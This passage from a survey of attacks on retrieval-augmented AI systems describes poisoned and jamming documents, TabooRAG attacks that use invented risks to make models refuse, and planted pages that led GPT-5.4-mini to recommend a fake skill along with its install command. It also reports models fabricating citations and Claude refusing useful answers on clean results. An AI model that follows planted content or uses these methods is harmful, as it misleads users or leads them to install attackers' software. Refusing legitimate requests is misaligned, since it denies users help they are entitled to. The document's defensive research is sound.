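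Dahal and Xiong also tried planting a passage that would give the false answer only in combination with an honest one. The attack could be hard to detect because the planted passage need not state the final answer, but it rarely worked as intended. Of 311 attempts with Llama 3 8B, 27 produced the attacker's text, and only 7 of these required both passages. The larger model had no cases that required both.

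All of these results need some caution, and the large differences between defences are more reliable than the exact percentages. Each test with PoisonedRAG's passages covers only 100 questions, and groups of ten questions share planted passages, so the results within a group are not independent. The researchers adapted TrustRAG and RobustRAG to a common system and did not reproduce them exactly. The judge also often returned an uncertain verdict. In a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, it did so on endorsement for 26 answers, and it agreed with the human label on 64 of the 69 answers where its verdict was definite.

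### Permission to abstain and fabricated citations

Permission to abstain has a clearer effect on citations that a model invents from memory. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave 12 open-weights models, without search access, 900 questions about US case law, scientific research and medicine. A third of the questions concerned works that did not exist, so any citation given in answer to them would be false. The study was pre-registered, so the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the models answered.

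One version of the prompt told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. This reduced the share of answers containing any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. The published totals imply that at most about 14% of answers under this prompt contained a fabricated citation, compared with about a third when the model received only the question. The improvement varied greatly between models. Total citations also fell by nearly half, so the prompt may have suppressed some real ones.

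Another version required at least two academic citations. Among models given further training after the initial stage, as chatbots are, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 39.5% to 68.9%. All of these rates depend on a judge model that searched for the cited works. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about 80% of the judge's fabrication verdicts were correct.

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, or mixes details of different works so that it matches no real one. The model lacks a source, and the abstention prompt lets it respond that it has none. A reader or program can often detect the fabrication by looking up the reference.

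With a poisoned citation, the agent has read a real page that states the claim, so it has no reason to abstain under the same prompt. Looking up the reference would appear to confirm the answer. Detecting the problem requires checking whether the page is right, which usually takes evidence that the attacker did not write.

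## How attackers can exploit a system that abstains

Some attackers want a system to abstain. A diving centre with a bad safety record, for example, would benefit if a search agent replied that it could find no reliable information about accidents there. The attacker only needs to make the system abstain and doesn't have to come up with a convincing false answer.

Some of the abstention tests described earlier are easier to exploit than others. If a system abstains when its sources conflict, one page that contradicts the true answer may be enough to make it abstain. The sufficiency test has the same weakness, since contradictory passages count as insufficient. The entailment and corroboration tests are harder to exploit because adding a page doesn't remove the honest pages, although enough planted pages can push the honest ones out of the results.

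An attack meant to plant a false answer can accidentally suppress the right one. Korn's debate system and the building-regulations assistant, which both used fixed collections, repeated few or no planted answers but left most of the attacked questions without a clear answer. That would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to suppress the right answers.

### Jamming with one document

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied suppression as an attack in its own right and called it jamming. Their attacker knows the exact question a user will ask, can add one document to a fixed collection and keep editing it, and can test questions on the system. The attacker can't change other documents and doesn't know which models the system uses. A business that posts on a review site to keep complaints out of an AI-generated summary would be in a similar position.

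The researchers tried to make the system refuse to answer on three grounds: that the information was missing, that an answer might be harmful, and that an answer might be misleading. In their main method, they adjusted the document by trial and error, without using commands, until the system stopped answering.

They tested six small open models, all now old, on 100 questions from each of two standard sets. The system retrieved five passages per question. A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack, rightly or wrongly, but not afterwards. The attack jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the collection, the retriever and the kind of refusal. Usually, four of the five retrieved passages were still genuine. A further test showed that the content of the planted document caused the refusals, not the loss of the passage it replaced.

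This version of the attack had practical weaknesses. Each document took thousands of trial queries to make and worked mainly on the system it was made for. The documents jammed 0 to 19% of questions on the other five models and 0 to 13% on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The text was also so unnatural that a perplexity filter could separate it almost perfectly from clean passages.

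Rewording the user's question reduced the jamming rate to between 2% and 16%, but on the unpoisoned collection it made the system lose 5 to 14% of answers and gain only 6 to 10%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five helped less, reducing the rate from 66% to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another.

Shafran and colleagues also argue that standard safety scores don't capture this weakness and that models may even score higher for having it, because a model that readily refuses doubtful requests is easier to jam. Of the three models they could compare on one benchmark, Llama 2 7B had the best overall trustworthiness score and was the easiest to jam, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

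### Blocking that transfers between models

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabooRAG, a later attack that needs no trial queries to the target. The attacker tests a document on a separate system, then plants it in the target's collection. The document reads naturally and contains no commands, but it links the subject of a harmless question to invented risks, so a cautious model treats the question as one it shouldn't answer.

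The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 200 questions from each of three standard sets. They excluded questions that a model had failed to answer without an attack. On average, TabooRAG blocked 66.2% of the remaining questions, or 62.1% when a filter screened new documents for hidden commands. About 85% of the 600 questions were far from any sensitive topic.

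For GPT-5.2, the results can be separated into how often the system retrieved the planted document and how often the attack succeeded:

| GPT-5.2, fixed collections | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming: document retrieved | 96.3% | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Jamming: answer blocked | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| TabooRAG: document retrieved | 82.4% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| TabooRAG: answer blocked | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

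When the system retrieved a TabooRAG document, GPT-5.2 failed to answer in roughly 93 to 97% of cases. The older jamming documents reached the model more often but usually had no effect.

GPT-5.2 also wrote the planted documents and judged the answers, which may have influenced its own results. But the attack worked on every model, including those that had no part in preparing it. On most models, it succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, two attacks described earlier. The comparison is rough because those attacks try to plant a chosen false answer rather than block answers.

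The same documents tended to block models from different companies. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to refuse over similar kinds of risk. Results from other model families could predict whether a document would block a given model, with an average score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Consulting a second company's model may therefore give less protection than it appears to.

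Most defences had little effect. A second check on each refusal reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 by at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the planted document, which gives a plausible safety reason for refusing. A fake-news classifier reduced the success rate on Natural Questions from 76.3% to 53.7%, but hardly helped on MS-MARCO. The success rate rose as the number of retrieved passages increased.

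RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, might do better, although neither study tested it. A blocking document would affect only the answer drawn from it, and RobustRAG leaves out passages that produce "I don't know". Ignoring abstentions protects true answers from suppression but also makes it easier to plant a claim that no other source discusses, as the Apollo-9 example showed.

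### What "I don't know" tells the user

Li and colleagues prompted each model to answer from the retrieved passages and to reply "I don't know" if the passages contained no answer. They counted that reply as a successful attack if the same model had answered the question from the unaltered collection. Their success rate therefore includes both safety refusals and replies that sound like ordinary abstention.

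Someone who asks about a film's cast and gets a safety refusal will probably suspect that something has gone wrong. "I don't know" instead suggests that the information isn't available, even though a genuine passage containing it may be in the prompt. The attack remained largely effective even when Li and colleagues put all the passages known to contain the answer into the prompt, so an abstention is weak evidence that the collection lacks an answer.

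Both blocking studies used fixed collections and questions known in advance. A search agent writes its own queries and can search again, so one blocking document might not reach it, or might have less effect if it does, though neither study measured this.

### When a model rejects a real product

A model can also withhold a useful answer when nobody is attacking it. Chen and colleagues found this in a separate test on skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in ten situations where a mistake could have serious consequences. The models saw either stored search results with no planted pages or results in which three planted pages of different types praised an invented skill.

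| OpenClaw skills, ten situations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills | 8 | 0 |
| Clean results: gave no useful answer | 10 | 0 |
| Planted pages: recommended the invented skill | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the command to install the invented skill every time. A user who followed its advice would have run an attacker's software.

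The zero success rate of attacks on Claude is weak evidence that it can recognise planted pages here, because it also gave no useful answer when the search results were clean.

The risk of the task seems to have influenced Claude's rejections. Chen and colleagues changed four of the situations so that the skill would only read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then rejected OpenClaw in none of the four, but still gave no useful answer in three. It also made no false rejections in three clean tests with another agent system, Hermes Agent, or in eight with ordinary developer tools, so its doubts may have been partly about OpenClaw itself.

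The GPT models accepted invented skills more generally. Across 18 attacked cases covering OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Anthropic's own skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none. The samples are small, but they show why a test of planted claims should also measure how often a model rejects legitimate products.

### Requiring support for a rejection

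In tests with invented reviews, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (*Voluntary Servitude*, 2026) found that false safety warnings can turn agents away from honest providers. As a defence, they propose requiring independent support before an agent rejects a provider on safety grounds.

The rule is an instruction, added to the agent's prompt, to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts making it resemble one another in wording, timing or structure. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but must find independent support before ruling out the provider.

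Zendel and colleagues tested the rule on three models with 150 questions each about jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours. Each model read a prepared page of reviews instead of searching. An attack succeeded if the model made the attacker's invented company its main or only recommendation.

| | Recommended the attacker's company, without → with rule | Rejected an honest provider, without → with rule |
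|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% → 0.7% | 83.3% → 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% → 1.3% | 90.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% → 8.7% | 99.3% → 11.3% |
| All three | 68.4% → 3.6% | 90.9% → 4.0% |

With the rule, the models still told the user about the reported danger in 98.4% of answers, but they did not treat it as established.

The attacker in Zendel and colleagues' test did not adapt to the rule by spreading a warning across more accounts and websites in varied wording, so the 3.6% figure may not hold against one who does. Chen and colleagues' results give further reason for doubt, since their cautionary prompt also required independent sources but did not protect Gemini 3 Flash against several planted pages that cited one another.

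The rule also addresses only false warnings about competitors. An attacker can instead praise their own company, and the researchers did not test the rule against that. Without the rule, invented endorsements from institutions steered four of their six models more often than false warnings did. A system therefore also needs a similar requirement before it recommends a provider. That requirement alone would still let an attacker use false warnings to remove competitors.

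A genuine warning may come from only one person at first. If only one customer reports faulty diving equipment, the rule keeps the diving centre on the list until another source confirms the problem. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it. For a serious danger, it may be better to suspend the recommendation while the agent looks for confirmation, even though a false warning would then have some effect.

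### Comparing a false answer with a withheld one

The scoring used earlier to set a confidence threshold gave abstention a value of 0, as if withholding an answer did no harm. Suppose that it costs w points instead. With the other values unchanged, the system should answer when

p̂ > (c − w) / (1 + c)

where c is still the cost of a wrong answer. If c is 4, a withholding cost of 1 point lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. If withholding is as harmful as a wrong answer, the threshold falls to 0, so the system should always give its best answer.

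The harm from withholding an answer depends on the question. Someone who gets no bracelet recommendation can look elsewhere or buy nothing, but someone who asks whether their medicine has been recalled may keep taking it if the system replies that it found no information. A wrong answer could be just as dangerous, so lowering the threshold for answering isn't always the solution. The system may need to search further or direct the user to the regulator.

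A refusal shows the user that the question is still open, whereas a false answer may give no sign that anything is wrong. But Shafran and colleagues argue that refusals make an attack harder to detect, because they contain no claim to fact-check and models often refuse for ordinary reasons. The user may notice the missing answer without the system's operator suspecting an attack.

A high overall answer rate can also hide suppression, because an attacker chooses which questions go unanswered. A system that answers 95% of questions may look reliable even if the missing 5% includes every question about one company's safety record. Operators would be more likely to notice this if they tracked refusals by topic and checked for sudden increases after new documents appeared.

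### Partial answers and visible disagreement

An attacker gains less from a partial answer than from a full refusal. If an agent finds good evidence for a diving centre's prices and qualifications but conflicting reports about an accident, it can report the prices and qualifications and explain the disagreement about the accident. The attacker then casts doubt on one claim but doesn't suppress the others.

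In two studies, models sometimes gave partial answers instead of refusing outright. In the main SearchGEO tests, Claude flagged suspicious results and answered from the others. Under Zendel and colleagues' rule, models reported a warning without rejecting the provider. Neither study compared partial answers with full refusals, so these examples show only that models can respond this way.

Showing a disagreement can also help an attacker who wants to create doubt. If an answer presents an official inspection record and an anonymous accusation as equal views, the accusation gains credibility. The system should therefore state who made each claim, whether anyone independent supports it, and which side the evidence favours, if either.

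Partial answers work less well against attacks like TabooRAG, in which a planted document makes the whole subject seem forbidden, because the model may refuse to discuss any of it. The system could still name the page that led to the refusal. The user could then open the page and judge whether the restriction is real, and whoever runs the site or collection would know which document to investigate.
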